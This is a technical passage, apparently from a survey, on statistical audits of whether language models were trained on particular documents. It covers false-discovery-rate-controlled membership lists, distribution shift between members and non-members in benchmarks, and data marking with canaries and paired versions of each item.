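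Scaling roughly tripled the length of the lists, but from a very low base. These are the average shares of members recovered on WikiMIA for the same model as above:

| Target false discovery rate | Perplexity, unscaled | Perplexity, scaled | Min-K%, unscaled | Min-K%, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.46% | 1.65% | 1.69% | 5.90% |
| 20% | 2.37% | 10.88% | 7.69% | 28.67% |
| 30% | 6.77% | 30.61% | 20.79% | 53.31% |

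At the 10% level, the best result for any of the three models was 5.9%. Recovering half of the members required accepting that up to 30% of accusations might be wrong. Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. WikiMIA's members describe events before 2017 and its non-members describe events after 2023, so the method may be telling them apart partly by date.

An auditor who also has some confirmed members can estimate the share of non-members among the candidates from average scores. If non-members average 0, members average 1 and the candidates average 0.4, then about 60% of the candidates are non-members. Liu and colleagues found that using this estimate increased power further, but its guarantee also holds only in the limit.

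### Replacing the calibration set with paraphrases

Calibration documents are hard to find. To avoid needing them, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection*, adapted *knockoffs*, a statistical technique that compares each item with a synthetic stand-in. Their detector, KTD, uses a language model to paraphrase each candidate ten times and compares the original's score with the average score of the paraphrases. The difference, $W$, should tend to be positive for members, since the developer trained on the original wording.

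For a non-member, the method assumes that the original and its paraphrases are interchangeable, so $W$ is as likely to be below $-t$ as above $t$. The number of candidates with very negative values then indicates how many non-members have very positive ones. KTD lists every candidate with $W \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

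For example, if 40 candidates have a $W$ of at least 2 and three have a $W$ of −2 or less, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%, which is just low enough for a 10% level. Because of the added 1, a list at this level must have at least ten entries, however many candidates there are.

KTD's score is based on the model's gradient, which measures how much training on a text would change the weights. An auditor who can only query the model can't compute it. The guarantee also requires that the values of $W$ for different non-members be independent and, above all, that the paraphrases be interchangeable with the originals. Machine paraphrases rarely meet this second condition. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' small classifier distinguished GPT-4's paraphrases from the original texts almost perfectly. If the score generally rates human wording as more familiar to the model than a paraphraser's, $W$ will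 tend to be positive for non-members too.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens. They fine-tuned three small language models on the member texts and set a target of 10% for the share of wrong entries in the list. On WikiMIA, KTD recovered between 87% and nearly 100% of members, but between 19% and 23% of its entries were wrong. On BBC news articles, between 7% and 10% were wrong. On a set of BBC summaries, the share was close to the target for two models and 24% for the third.

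They attribute the failures to imperfect paraphrases. When they selected non-members whose $W$ values were balanced around zero, the error rate came back under control, but an auditor can't make that selection without already knowing which documents are non-members.

With a target false discovery rate of 5% on WikiMIA, Liu and colleagues measured a rate of 13.1% for KTD. When they applied their own method to the same statistic, $W$, comparing each candidate's value with those of real non-members, the rate fell to 4.9%. Since both methods used the same statistic, KTD probably missed the target because its assumption of symmetry failed.

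Hu and colleagues also present theorems in which power approaches 100% and the false discovery rate approaches zero as the number of paraphrases grows. The proofs treat the errors in the comparisons between an original and its paraphrases as if they averaged out. But every comparison includes the same original score, and adding paraphrases doesn't reduce the variation in that score, so the theorems are a poor reason to expect near-perfect lists.

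### Calibrating on other models

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* proposes MIAFdR, a method for image classifiers. The auditor trains surrogate models on data similar to the developer's, then trains a small classifier to separate the surrogates' outputs on their own training images from their outputs on other images. This classifier scores the audited model's outputs on the candidate images. The auditor compares these scores with calibration scores, which the classifier computes from the surrogates' outputs on held-out images.

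The method then replaces each p-value with an adjusted one,

$$p^{\text{adj}}_{(r)} = \min\left\{1,\ \min_{k \ge r} \frac{m}{k}\,p_{(k)}\right\},$$

and lists every candidate whose adjusted value is at most $q$. The paper presents this as a correction for the dependence between p-values, but it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in another form. In the ten-document example, the fourth adjusted value is 0.0875 and the fifth is 0.12, so a level of 0.1 gives the same list of four.

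The theorems assume that the candidate and calibration images are exchangeable. That isn't enough here, because the two sets of scores come from different models. If the surrogates are more or less confident than the audited model on images they haven't seen, the p-values will be wrong even if the images are exchangeable.

One of the reported results points to such an error. With CIFAR-10 images, half of them non-members, and a target of 15%, the measured false discovery rate was 14.5%. The paper describes this as close to the guarantee, but its theorem gives a bound of the target multiplied by the share of non-members, which is 7.5%. The measured rate is almost twice that, so the p-values for non-members were probably too small. The result met the target partly because half of the candidates were members, and a publisher whose candidates were mostly non-members would not have had that margin.

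### Listing clean items instead

Benchmark maintainers may instead need a list of the questions a model has not seen, so that they can evaluate it on those. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the hypotheses for this purpose. In its method, FTD, the null hypothesis for each item is that the developer used it, and rejecting that hypothesis declares the item clean. The false discovery rate is then the expected share of used items among those declared clean.

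Because of this reversal, FTD needs known members as comparison data rather than known non-members. It uses texts that a developer very probably trained on, such as old Wikipedia articles. It computes p-values with several membership scores, gives more weight to the scores that declare more items clean, and combines the p-values with the Cauchy formula. Because the weights depend on the same p-values, the theory covers only the limit of many items. FTD uses the combined p-value directly, whereas Niu and colleagues recalibrate the combined score on whole documents.

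Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on four datasets with a threshold of 15%, FTD kept the rate of false accusations below 10.1%. Ordinary detectors without such control reached up to 29.2%.

An accuser can't treat the items that FTD doesn't declare clean as a list of members, because some may be non-members for which the evidence was too weak. If the test has low power, most of them could be non-members.

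The table compares these methods with the one in the next part of this section.

| Method | Comparison data | What the theorem covers | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTD, by Hu and colleagues | Paraphrases of each candidate, with access to gradients | Any number of documents, if paraphrases are interchangeable with originals and the statistics are independent | 19–23% wrong on WikiMIA at a 10% target |
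| MIAFdR | Non-members scored on surrogate models | Any number of images, if they are exchangeable | 14.5% wrong at a 15% target |
| PTDI, by Liu and colleagues | Non-members scored on the audited model | The limit of many candidates (2026 version) | At most 5.9% of WikiMIA members recovered at a 10% target |
| FTD, by Zhang and colleagues | Presumed members | The limit of many items, for a list of clean items | Less than 10.1% wrong at a 15% target |
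| Benjamini–Hochberg on document p-values, by Niu and colleagues | Non-members scored on the audited model | Any number of documents, if calibration and non-member scores are exchangeable | From 11% to over 90% of members recovered at a 10% target, depending on the data |

The last method has the best guarantee for making an accusation. The guarantee holds for any number of documents and doesn't rely on paraphrases, surrogate models or an estimate of how many candidates are members.

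### How much of a collection a list recovers

The November 2026 study by Niu and colleagues is especially informative about power because it applies tests for single documents, whole collections and lists to the same data. Its auditor can obtain the probability of every token in a submitted text. The auditor scores each document using the fitted combination of membership scores, with the Cauchy rule for long documents. These scores are used both in the energy test on the whole collection and to compute the conformal p-values for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

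The study covers four datasets:

- **BookTection** contains excerpts from 165 books. The researchers treated 105 classics as probable members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members, and used them only for tests of single books.
- **Pile–arXiv** contains scientific papers. The Pythia-6.9B model had trained on 79,046 of them, and another 4,841 came from held-out parts of the same dataset.
- **Cosmopedia** contains synthetic educational text. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 of its documents, passing over them ten times.
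- **HealthCareMagic** contains patients' questions and the answers to them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 89,732 records, passing over them twice.

For the two fine-tuned models, the auditor could also query the original model and see how much fine-tuning had changed each document's score. This is realistic when a company adapts a public model, but not when it trains one from scratch.

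No single score worked well everywhere. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's loss to the original model's loss detected 10.8% of members on Cosmopedia at a 1% false positive rate, but only 1.5% on HealthCareMagic. Another score, which measures how a document's likelihood changes when the auditor puts a masked version of it in front, detected 2.6% on Cosmopedia and 29.3% on HealthCareMagic. The fitted combination did better than either score on both datasets.

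For the collection tests and lists, Niu and colleagues drew 1,000 random collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents for each setting and varied the share of members from 10% to 100%. They ran the energy test at the 5% level and set the false discovery rate at 10%.

| | Pile–arXiv | Cosmopedia | HealthCareMagic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members detected one at a time, at a 1% false positive rate | 15.6% | 15.2% | 53.5% |
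| Members detected one at a time, at a 5% false positive rate | 23.0% | 39.0% | 82.1% |
| Collections flagged when half the documents are members | About 75% to 100% | 96.7% to 100% | 100% |
| Members listed when half the documents are members | Under 10% | Under a third | About 75% |
| Largest share of members listed at any mix | 11–13% | Under a third | Over 90% |

The average share of wrong entries stayed below 10% in all of these main experiments. Within each setting, the researchers redrew the candidates but kept the same calibration set. The results therefore show that these calibration sets were good enough, but not how much the error rate would vary with others. The guarantee also becomes looser if the calibration documents aren't quite comparable with the candidates.

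On Pile–arXiv, the list recovered only 11–13% of members even when every paper in the collection was a member and a false accusation was impossible. The auditor doesn't know that every paper is a member and has to apply the same cut-offs as in any other audit. If the list contains a share $r$ of the candidates, the cut-off is a false positive rate of $0.1r$. To list half of a collection made up entirely of members, the test would have to detect half of them at a 5% false positive rate, but it detects only 23%. It can list about 15%, since it detects 15.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In collections of 100 or fewer, chance shortens the average list a little further.

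The same reasoning explains the results on the other two datasets. On Cosmopedia, the single-document detection rate at the 1% level is no better than on Pile–arXiv, but it rises much faster as the threshold loosens, so the list can be longer. On HealthCareMagic, the test detects 82% of members at the 5% level, and a list can include most of the members.

More calibration documents wouldn't have changed much in the smaller collections. With 30 candidates and a level of 10%, a list can include a single entry with as few as 299 calibration documents, and on HealthCareMagic the researchers got similar results with 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. The Pile–arXiv lists were limited by the weak trace that a single paper leaves during pretraining. Niu and colleagues suggest that documents leave a stronger trace in fine-tuning because the model passes over them repeatedly. This is plausible, but the experiments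 also differ in their models, their texts and whether the auditor could query an original model.

A hospital or medical website that suspects a company of fine-tuning a public model on its records may therefore be able to name most of the records involved. But a scientific publisher whose papers went into pretraining could have strong evidence that the developer used the collection and still be unable to name more than a handful of the papers. With 100 papers, 50 of them members, the energy test flagged the collection essentially every time, while the list contained fewer than five of the 50 members on average. A paper gets onto the list only if its score is higher than almost all of the calibration scores.

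## Checking that the known non-members are comparable

Conformal p-values, collection tests and lists all depend on the known non-members being comparable to the suspect documents. This assumption is the most likely to fail in real audits, because the two groups often differ in ways unrelated to training. Researchers call such a difference *distribution shift*.

### Where known non-members come from

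The easiest non-members to find are texts published after the model's training cutoff, which the developer can't have used. But these texts mention newer names and events, which can raise the model's loss.

Private text, such as internal reports, can date from the same years as the suspect documents. But people write differently for colleagues than for the public, so a newspaper's internal memos are a poor comparison for its articles.

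Unpublished drafts are more comparable, since they share an author, topic and date with the published text. Maini and colleagues suggested using them for dataset inference. Zhang and colleagues object that the final version of an article usually differs from its drafts in quality, completeness and structure, so a model might give it a higher probability than the drafts even if it was trained on no version of the article.

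Some open datasets also have an official held-out split, which their creators set aside before training. A random split would be ideal, but later processing can make the held-out data differ from the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with the Pile. For some of the Pythia models, the developers removed duplicates from the training part but not the held-out part, so the two parts no longer had the same distribution.

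The benchmark MIMIR tries to fix this by removing held-out texts that overlap with the training data, but this also treats the two groups differently. If a rare document has two copies, deduplication leaves one when both are in the training part but keeps both when they are in the held-out part, because MIMIR checks held-out texts only against training texts. Wang and colleagues report that earlier researchers found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the two groups on some of these splits with an AUC of up to 0.86. The sound approach is to remove duplicates from the whole dataset before splitting it at random, which only the dataset's creators can do.

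### Telling the groups apart without the model

The most direct evidence of distribution shift comes from *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* by Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024). They tried to separate members from non-members in eight published datasets for testing membership inference, without querying any model. Any success of such a *blind baseline* must come from differences between the texts.

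They used three simple methods. The first extracts the dates mentioned in a text and classifies the text as a member if they all fall before a threshold. The second is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. They trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The third searches part of the data for words or short strings that are common in members and rare in non-members, then looks for them in the remaining texts.

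The blind baselines beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets. These are six of the results:

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Members detected at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | Members detected at a 1% false positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
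| arXiv, one month against the next | Same | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Same | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Same | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, where members describe older events than non-members, the date rule alone detected 52.3% of members, more than the best attack. For the arXiv papers in the third row, checking the years in the citations was enough, because every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was a member.

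The last three rows are more worrying because the creators of those datasets had tried to remove the shift. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the online library added the non-members later, after it had changed the format of its prefaces (for example, links ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html"). Even without the formatting, a blind baseline detected 16.6% of members from the text of the books.

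LAION-MI's non-members are foreign captions translated into English, narrowed to a subset that was hard to distinguish from the members on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as non-breaking spaces, so a caption containing one was almost certainly a member. Word frequencies can also change within a month. The terms "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" became about 25 times more common in arXiv papers between February and March 2023, because GPT-4 came out that March and a major computer vision conference had its deadline.

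Despite these results, the attacks may still use some information from the models. An attack that detects 43% of WikiMIA's members could be detecting signs of training, differences in dates, or both, and the dataset gives no way to tell which.

### Later confirmations

*FiMMIA* (2025) applied model-free classifiers to recent text and image benchmarks and found severe shifts between members and non-members in most of them. It rated LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, which seems to contradict Das and colleagues. The results may differ because *FiMMIA* describes general image features, while Das and colleagues searched the captions for rare characters. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) describes two sources of bias in tests of models that handle both images and text: members and non-members may date from different periods or come from different datasets.

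WikiMIA is still in use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that an updated version, WikiMIA-24, probably has the same flaw because it moves the date boundary without changing how the data is collected. The paper still reports results on these benchmarks because hardly any others work for OpenAI's closed models.

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well membership scores work when the groups do match. Wang and colleagues used the order in which Pythia models read their training data. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts just before and just after a given point in training come from the same distribution. A model saved at that point has seen only the first group. Four blind baselines had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on these texts, as expected. None of the six membership scores tested was significantly above chance on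 any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) got somewhat better results on OLMo 2 by matching members to non-members in nine kinds of data. It matched total length and word frequencies in every kind, and dates and quality where possible. A bag-of-words classifier then had an AUC within 0.02 of 0.50 on each kind. The best membership score had an average AUC of 0.68, mainly because curated mathematics problems were easy to detect.

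They then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones of similar length. The AUC of every score they retested changed significantly on at least three of seven kinds of data, by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On mathematical web pages, the resulting mismatch raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib, which adjusts for how well a text compresses, by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide real use of the data as well as exaggerate the evidence for it.

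### What results on WikiMIA can show

PTDI, the method with scaled p-values from the previous section, met its error targets on WikiMIA, but this is weak evidence about a real audit because of how Liu and colleagues divided the data. In each trial, they split the dataset randomly in half, used the non-members in one half as the calibration set, and took the candidates from the other half. The calibration documents and the non-member candidates therefore came from the same pool of recent pages. This made them exchangeable by construction, so error control was to be expected.

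The members, however, were all older pages, so a score that depended only on a page's age would have passed the same test. Suppose the text-only classifier of Das and colleagues, fitted on other pages, performed as well on PTDI's 858 candidates as it did in their own study. At a 5% threshold it would flag about 436 of the 460 members and 20 of the 398 non-members. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at the 10% level would accept this list, since 0.05 is below $0.1 \times 456/858 \approx 0.053$. The auditor would recover 95% of the members, with about 4% of the list wrong, without querying the model.

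In a real audit, the false accusations would come from old pages that the developer left out of the training data, and WikiMIA contains no such pages. If old unused pages score one standard deviation higher than recent ones, a threshold that flags 1% of the recent pages flags about 9% of the old ones, but an experiment on WikiMIA would measure only the 1%.

None of this affects PTDI's theorem, which assumes comparable calibration data. But PTDI's power figures on ArXivTection warrant the same caution as those on WikiMIA because, according to Das and colleagues, ArXivTection also separates members from non-members by date. They also expected BookTection, which Niu and colleagues used to test single books, to share the flaws of BookMIA, the dataset it extends.

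### Comparisons close to the cutoff

Comparing documents from just before the cutoff with documents from just after it does not eliminate drift, which appears even within a month. Zhang and colleagues raise several other objections to this approach.

The first limitation is that comparing articles from around April 2023 can support claims only about articles from early 2023, not about those from the decades before.

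It may also have little power. A cutoff is the date of the newest data, and the developer may have crawled a site a year earlier. None of the site's articles from the month before the cutoff would then be members, even if the developer used its whole older archive. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so the training data contains fewer copies of them and the model is less likely to have memorized them.

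Finally, published cutoff dates can be wrong. Developers sometimes update a model without changing the official date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. As a result, some "known non-members" could be members. In a rank-based test, this error mostly favors the developer, because members in the calibration set tend to have high scores, which raises the suspect document's p-value and makes an accusation less likely.

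### Publishing a text changes other texts

When an owner publishes a text, other people quote it, review it and write about it, and the developer may train on what they write. Zhang and colleagues argue that this undermines the comparison with unpublished drafts, however similar the drafts are to the published text.

Suppose an author draws the published version $x$ at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of equally plausible versions. If the model $f$ does not depend on the draw, then

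$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\left[\,x \text{ ranks among the top } k \text{ of } \mathcal{X} \text{ under } f\,\right] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

In the Harry Potter example, if J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name from a list of 100, the published name would have at most a 1% chance of ranking first under a model that doesn't depend on the draw. But a model trained on writing about the novels does depend on it. If she had drawn "Leo Osborne", that name would very likely have ranked first instead, so the false positive rate is close to 100%.

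To calculate the correct rate, the auditor would have to repeat the same steps for each name on the list: change every mention on the web, account for effects such as the popularity of "Harry" as a name for newborns, and retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about writers who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence. A model could produce such a summary from the books' Wikipedia pages alone.

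Private memos and articles published after the cutoff have the same problem as drafts, because nobody could have quoted them in time for the training data. So most known non-members lack the surrounding discussion that a published suspect document may have. The effect could be negligible for an article that nobody cited, but for a famous book it could outweigh everything else. Zhang and colleagues recommend meaningless random marks, because nobody has a reason to write about them.

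### Moving from single documents to lists

Liu and colleagues respond to this critique in an appendix to their paper on PTDI. They accept that outsiders can't rigorously test a single document on a large model, so they change the claim. They argue that the accuser in litigation needs a credible list with a bounded share of wrong entries.

This answers the "bad model" objection because the guarantee applies to the average over many candidates, and an unused document on which the model happens to behave strangely is only one of them.

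The objections about comparability remain. If every candidate is older than the calibration documents, or better known, the p-values of the unused candidates are all too small, and adding candidates doesn't average out the error. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution, and they warn that a large divergence may invalidate the guarantee. The two papers therefore disagree less about statistics than about whether an outsider can find suitable non-members. The evidence on that question favors Zhang and colleagues, at least for published text that the owner did not mark in advance.

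### How much a mismatch can cost

Exact comparability is too much to expect, so it helps to know how quickly the guarantees degrade. Niu and colleagues measure the departure from exchangeability with the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $d$ be the distance between the actual joint distribution of all the scores and one that satisfies the exchangeability condition exactly. For $n$ calibration documents and $m$ candidates, of which $m_0$ are non-members, they prove that

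$$\Pr[p_i \le a] \le \frac{\lfloor a(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} + d, \qquad \mathrm{FDR} \le \frac{m_0}{m}\,q + d,$$

where the first bound applies to each non-member $i$. The false positive rate of the energy test on a whole collection also rises by at most $d$.

The first bound follows from the definition, since a false accusation is an event, so its probability can change by at most $d$. The share of wrong entries on a list is always between 0 and 1, so its expected value can also change by at most $d$.

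With $d = 0.05$, the limit on the false positive rate of a test at the 5% level doubles to 10%. A list with a target false discovery rate of 10% could have a rate of up to 15%, or up to 11% if only 60% of the candidates are non-members. The increase is proportionally largest for the strongest claims. An unused document could get a p-value of 0.001 or less up to 5.1% of the time, instead of 0.1%. Adding calibration documents would not remove this extra error.

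The bound covers the worst case, and the actual increase in the false positive rate is often smaller. If a normally distributed score is 0.2 standard deviations too high for one suspect document, $d$ is about 0.08. At the 1% level, the bound then allows a false positive rate of up to 9%, while the actual rate is about 1.7%. For 100 independent candidates all shifted by the same amount, the distance from the unshifted distribution is about 0.68, so the bound is almost uninformative.

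An auditor can't determine $d$ from the data, because it depends on how unused documents would score and the auditor doesn't know which candidates are unused. If the candidates score higher than the calibration set, the cause could be training, a mismatch between the two sets, or both. Attributing the difference to training alone would assume that there is no mismatch, which is what the auditor needs to check. The distance also depends on the joint distribution of all the scores, and the auditor has only one draw from that distribution.

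Niu and colleagues showed this danger with the medical records from the study in the previous section. They kept the document scores the same and changed only the mix of answer lengths in the calibration set. As the share of long answers rose, the lists included more members, but the false discovery rate also rose. It exceeded its 10% target when the calibration set consisted largely of long answers and 10% of the records in the collections were members.

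The long unused answers presumably tended to score lower, which made the candidates look suspicious by comparison. The failure appeared at the lowest share of members because there was little room for error there. The exact bound is already 9% with 90% non-members, compared with 5% with 50%. An auditor would have had no warning, since the only visible change would have been a longer list.

### Checks an auditor can run

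The auditor trains a classifier to separate the candidates from the calibration documents using only their text, then tests it on documents it has not seen. An AUC well above 0.5 means that the text of the two groups differs. This is a warning, but it does not prove that the groups are unsuitable for comparison, because the model's score may not respond to the difference. For example, a changed file extension might have little effect on the loss.

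An AUC near 0.5 rules out only differences that are large enough to detect and of a kind the classifier can learn. With 1,000 test documents per group, as in *CheckMIABench*, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.013. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations gives an AUC of 0.514, which is too close to chance to detect. But if the membership score shifts by that much, a test at the 5% level comparing the averages of two groups of 1,000 documents produces a false accusation about 30% of the time. The LAION-MI example shows that groups can also match on average but differ in their rare cases.

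A text-only classifier can't detect some differences. Zhang and colleagues cite statistics showing that "Leo" and "Osborne" are as common in Britain as "Harry" and "Potter", so you can't tell from the names alone which pair became famous. The developer's filtering can also create a hidden mismatch. If a developer keeps the better-written half of an archive, the calibration documents may match the whole archive but not the rejected half, and only the rejected half can produce false accusations. Shi and colleagues knew the filters for OLMo 2, so they could take non-members from just below the quality threshold and members from just above it, but outsiders rarely know the threshold.

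The auditor can repeat the whole audit on control models, which can't have trained on the suspect documents, as Oren and colleagues did with a biomedical model. If the audit also flags the controls, something other than training explains at least part of the result. This catches differences between the suspect documents and the known non-members that affect language models but that a small classifier misses.

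A clean result is less conclusive, because the control may not respond to the documents as the audited model does. For example, the suspect articles might be from 2019 and the calibration articles from 2026, with a control trained in 2017. All the articles would be new to the control, but the audited model would have learned about the events of 2019 from other sources. The control would also predate anything people wrote about the suspect articles. The ideal control would have the same cutoff and data as the audited model, apart from the disputed documents, and normally only the developer could train it.

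The auditor can select calibration documents that match the candidates in date, length and topic. *OLMo-Detect* shows that careful matching can remove the differences that a bag-of-words classifier detects. But matching may not remove differences in anything the auditor didn't measure, such as how often other people quoted a document. Matching on dates is impossible if every known non-member postdates the cutoff.

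**Weighting.** Instead of discarding documents, the auditor can give more weight to the types that the calibration set underrepresents. Liu and colleagues suggest weighted conformal p-values as a direction for future work. If $w_i$ is the weight of calibration document $i$ and $w_0$ that of the suspect, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{w_0 + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s_0} w_i}{w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

A document's weight is the frequency of its type among unused candidates divided by the frequency of that type in the calibration set. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration answers are long, but half of the unused candidates are. Long answers get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and short ones get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If one long and three short calibration answers score at least as high as a short suspect answer, the ordinary p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05, and the weighted p-value is 10.625/102.5, or about 0.10.

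This corrects for length only if answers of the same length are otherwise comparable. The auditor also has to estimate the weights without knowing which candidates are unused, which makes the guarantee approximate. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg lists relied on swapping equally weighted scores, so it doesn't automatically apply when the weights differ. Weighting also can't correct for a type of text that is missing from the calibration set, such as articles from 2019 when the set contains only articles from 2026.

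**Several calibration sets.** Niu and colleagues advise auditors to document where their calibration data came from and to test how much the conclusion depends on it. One way to test this is to choose several plausible calibration sets in advance, compute a p-value from each and report the largest. The largest p-value is valid if at least one of the sets is comparable, even if the auditor doesn't know which one. This lowers power, and the method fails if all the sets share a flaw. For example, an auditor might use sets of drafts, memos and recent articles, none of which were on the web when the developer collected the training data.

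## Marking data before publication, for a guarantee that holds for any model

Owners who have not yet published their data can make their own comparable non-members instead of searching for them. They prepare several versions of a text or image, publish one at random and keep the others secret. All the versions share the same author, topic, date and style, and only chance determined which one was published. A text or image published this way is called *marked data*.

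### The rank lemma

Suppose an owner has $N$ candidate versions and publishes one of them, $x$, drawn with equal probability. Later, the auditor scores all $N$ candidates on the suspect model $f$. The rank of a candidate is the number of candidates, including itself, that score at least as high. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model does not depend on the draw, then

$$\Pr\left[\text{rank}_f(x) \le k\right] \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

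The proof starts with a fixed model, so every candidate has a fixed score and rank. As in the proof for conformal p-values, at most $k$ candidates can have a rank of $k$ or less. The owner's draw picks one of these candidates with probability at most $k/N$. This bound holds for every model, so it also holds on average over any training process.

For example, an owner generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in a web page. The auditor will accuse the developer if the published string ranks in the top 10 of the 1,000. If the developer never used the page, the probability of an accusation is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If the published string ranks seventh, the p-value is 0.007.

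This is the same calculation as a conformal p-value with the 999 unpublished strings as the calibration set. The owner's random draw makes the strings exchangeable, whereas in an ordinary audit the auditor has to assume that the documents found are exchangeable. The guarantee holds for each model individually and applies to the disputed page itself rather than to a population of similar pages.

Random strings also remove the shortage of calibration data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news provider could add a random nine-digit identifier to each article, which gives a billion candidates. The auditor can't score them all but can draw 9,999 others at random and rank the published identifier among the 10,000. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.0001, and scoring the candidates requires only queries to the model.

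### What the draw must satisfy

The lemma has two conditions. The first is that the owner draws the published version at random, with equal probabilities. An author who writes ten openings to a story and publishes the best one does not meet this condition, because a model might score the best opening highest even without training on it.

The owner also needs proof that the draw took place. Otherwise, the owner could query the model first and then choose 999 "unpublished" strings to which the model assigns low probability. Depositing the candidates and the result of the draw with a third party before publication would prevent this.

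The second condition is that nothing in the training data depends on the draw if the developer did not use the marked data. The Harry Potter example failed this condition because people wrote about the name that Rowling published. Marks should therefore be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a short string of random characters in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, which hardly anyone but a crawler would read.

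If another site republishes an article with its mark intact, a model trained on that copy will depend on which mark was drawn. A rejection therefore shows only that the marked text reached the training data by some route. To distinguish licensed from unlicensed routes, an owner could draw a separate mark for each licensee's copy.

As with conformal p-values, any score is valid if the auditor fixes it without using the result of the draw.

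### Random strings

Privacy researchers call a planted string like this a *canary* and use it to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. Zhang and colleagues note that Meeus and colleagues proposed canaries for copyright disputes under the name "copyright traps", but without a rank test or a bound on the false positive rate.

The data watermarks of Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) are random character strings that the owner adds to documents. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes the test for these watermarks as measuring how many standard deviations the model's loss on the published string lies from its average loss on strings it has not seen. Converting this number to a p-value requires assuming a distribution for the losses, which Bouaziz and colleagues take to be normal.

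Assuming a normal distribution matters most for the strongest claims. Under that assumption, a loss at least four standard deviations below the average has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. Without it, the probability could be as high as 1 in 17. If the auditor uses ranks instead and the published string ranks first among 1,000, the auditor can report a p-value of 0.001 whatever the distribution.

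*Winter Soldier* presents a more elaborate design, in which the secret never appears in the published data:

1. The owner draws a secret prompt and a secret response. Each token of the response is a uniform random draw from the model's vocabulary of $V$ tokens.
2. Using a similar model, the owner crafts texts that should change a model's weights in much the same direction as training on the secret would. The owner scatters these texts through the dataset.
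3. The auditor sends the secret prompt to the suspect model and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's $\ell$ likeliest next tokens.

If the model is independent of the draw, each secret token is among the $\ell$ most likely with probability exactly $\ell/V$, so the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. With $\ell = 20$ and a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, $\ell/V$ is about 0.0004. If 3 of 20 secret tokens are hits, the p-value is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$.

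Bouaziz and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with crafted texts making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They obtained p-values below $10^{-55}$. The auditor needs only the model's most likely tokens, not the probability of every token, but the owner must know the suspect model's tokenizer and architecture in advance. Plain canaries gave a stronger signal in these experiments, but developers can more easily filter them out of a model's output.

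### Two versions of each item

A mark can also be a small change to the content. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) make two versions of every item. For an image, they add a faint pattern to get one version and subtract it to get the other. They choose the pattern to make the two versions as different as possible to an image-recognition model, while limiting the change to each pixel. For a sentence, they generate two paraphrases. The owner then tosses a coin for each item to decide which version to publish.

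The auditor scores both versions on the suspect model and counts a win each time the published one scores higher. If the developer used none of the data, each comparison is a fair coin toss. The number of wins $W$ among $n$ items then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for $w$ wins is

$$p = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}(n, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge w\right].$$

With 1,000 items, the expected number of wins is 500 and the standard deviation is about 16. If the published version wins 550 times, the p-value is about 0.0009. Ties should count as losses, which can only make the test more conservative.

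The guarantee holds however similar the items are to each other. Correlated passages made the t-test's result misleading in the blog experiment, but here the independence comes from the owner's coin tosses. Even if the items are 1,000 photographs of the same cat, the tosses are independent and the binomial formula is exact.

The number of items an owner needs depends on how often the published versions win the comparisons. At a 55% win rate, about 620 items give 80% power at the 5% level. If the developer trained on only half of the items, the overall win rate falls to 52.5%, and the owner needs about 2,500 items for the same power.

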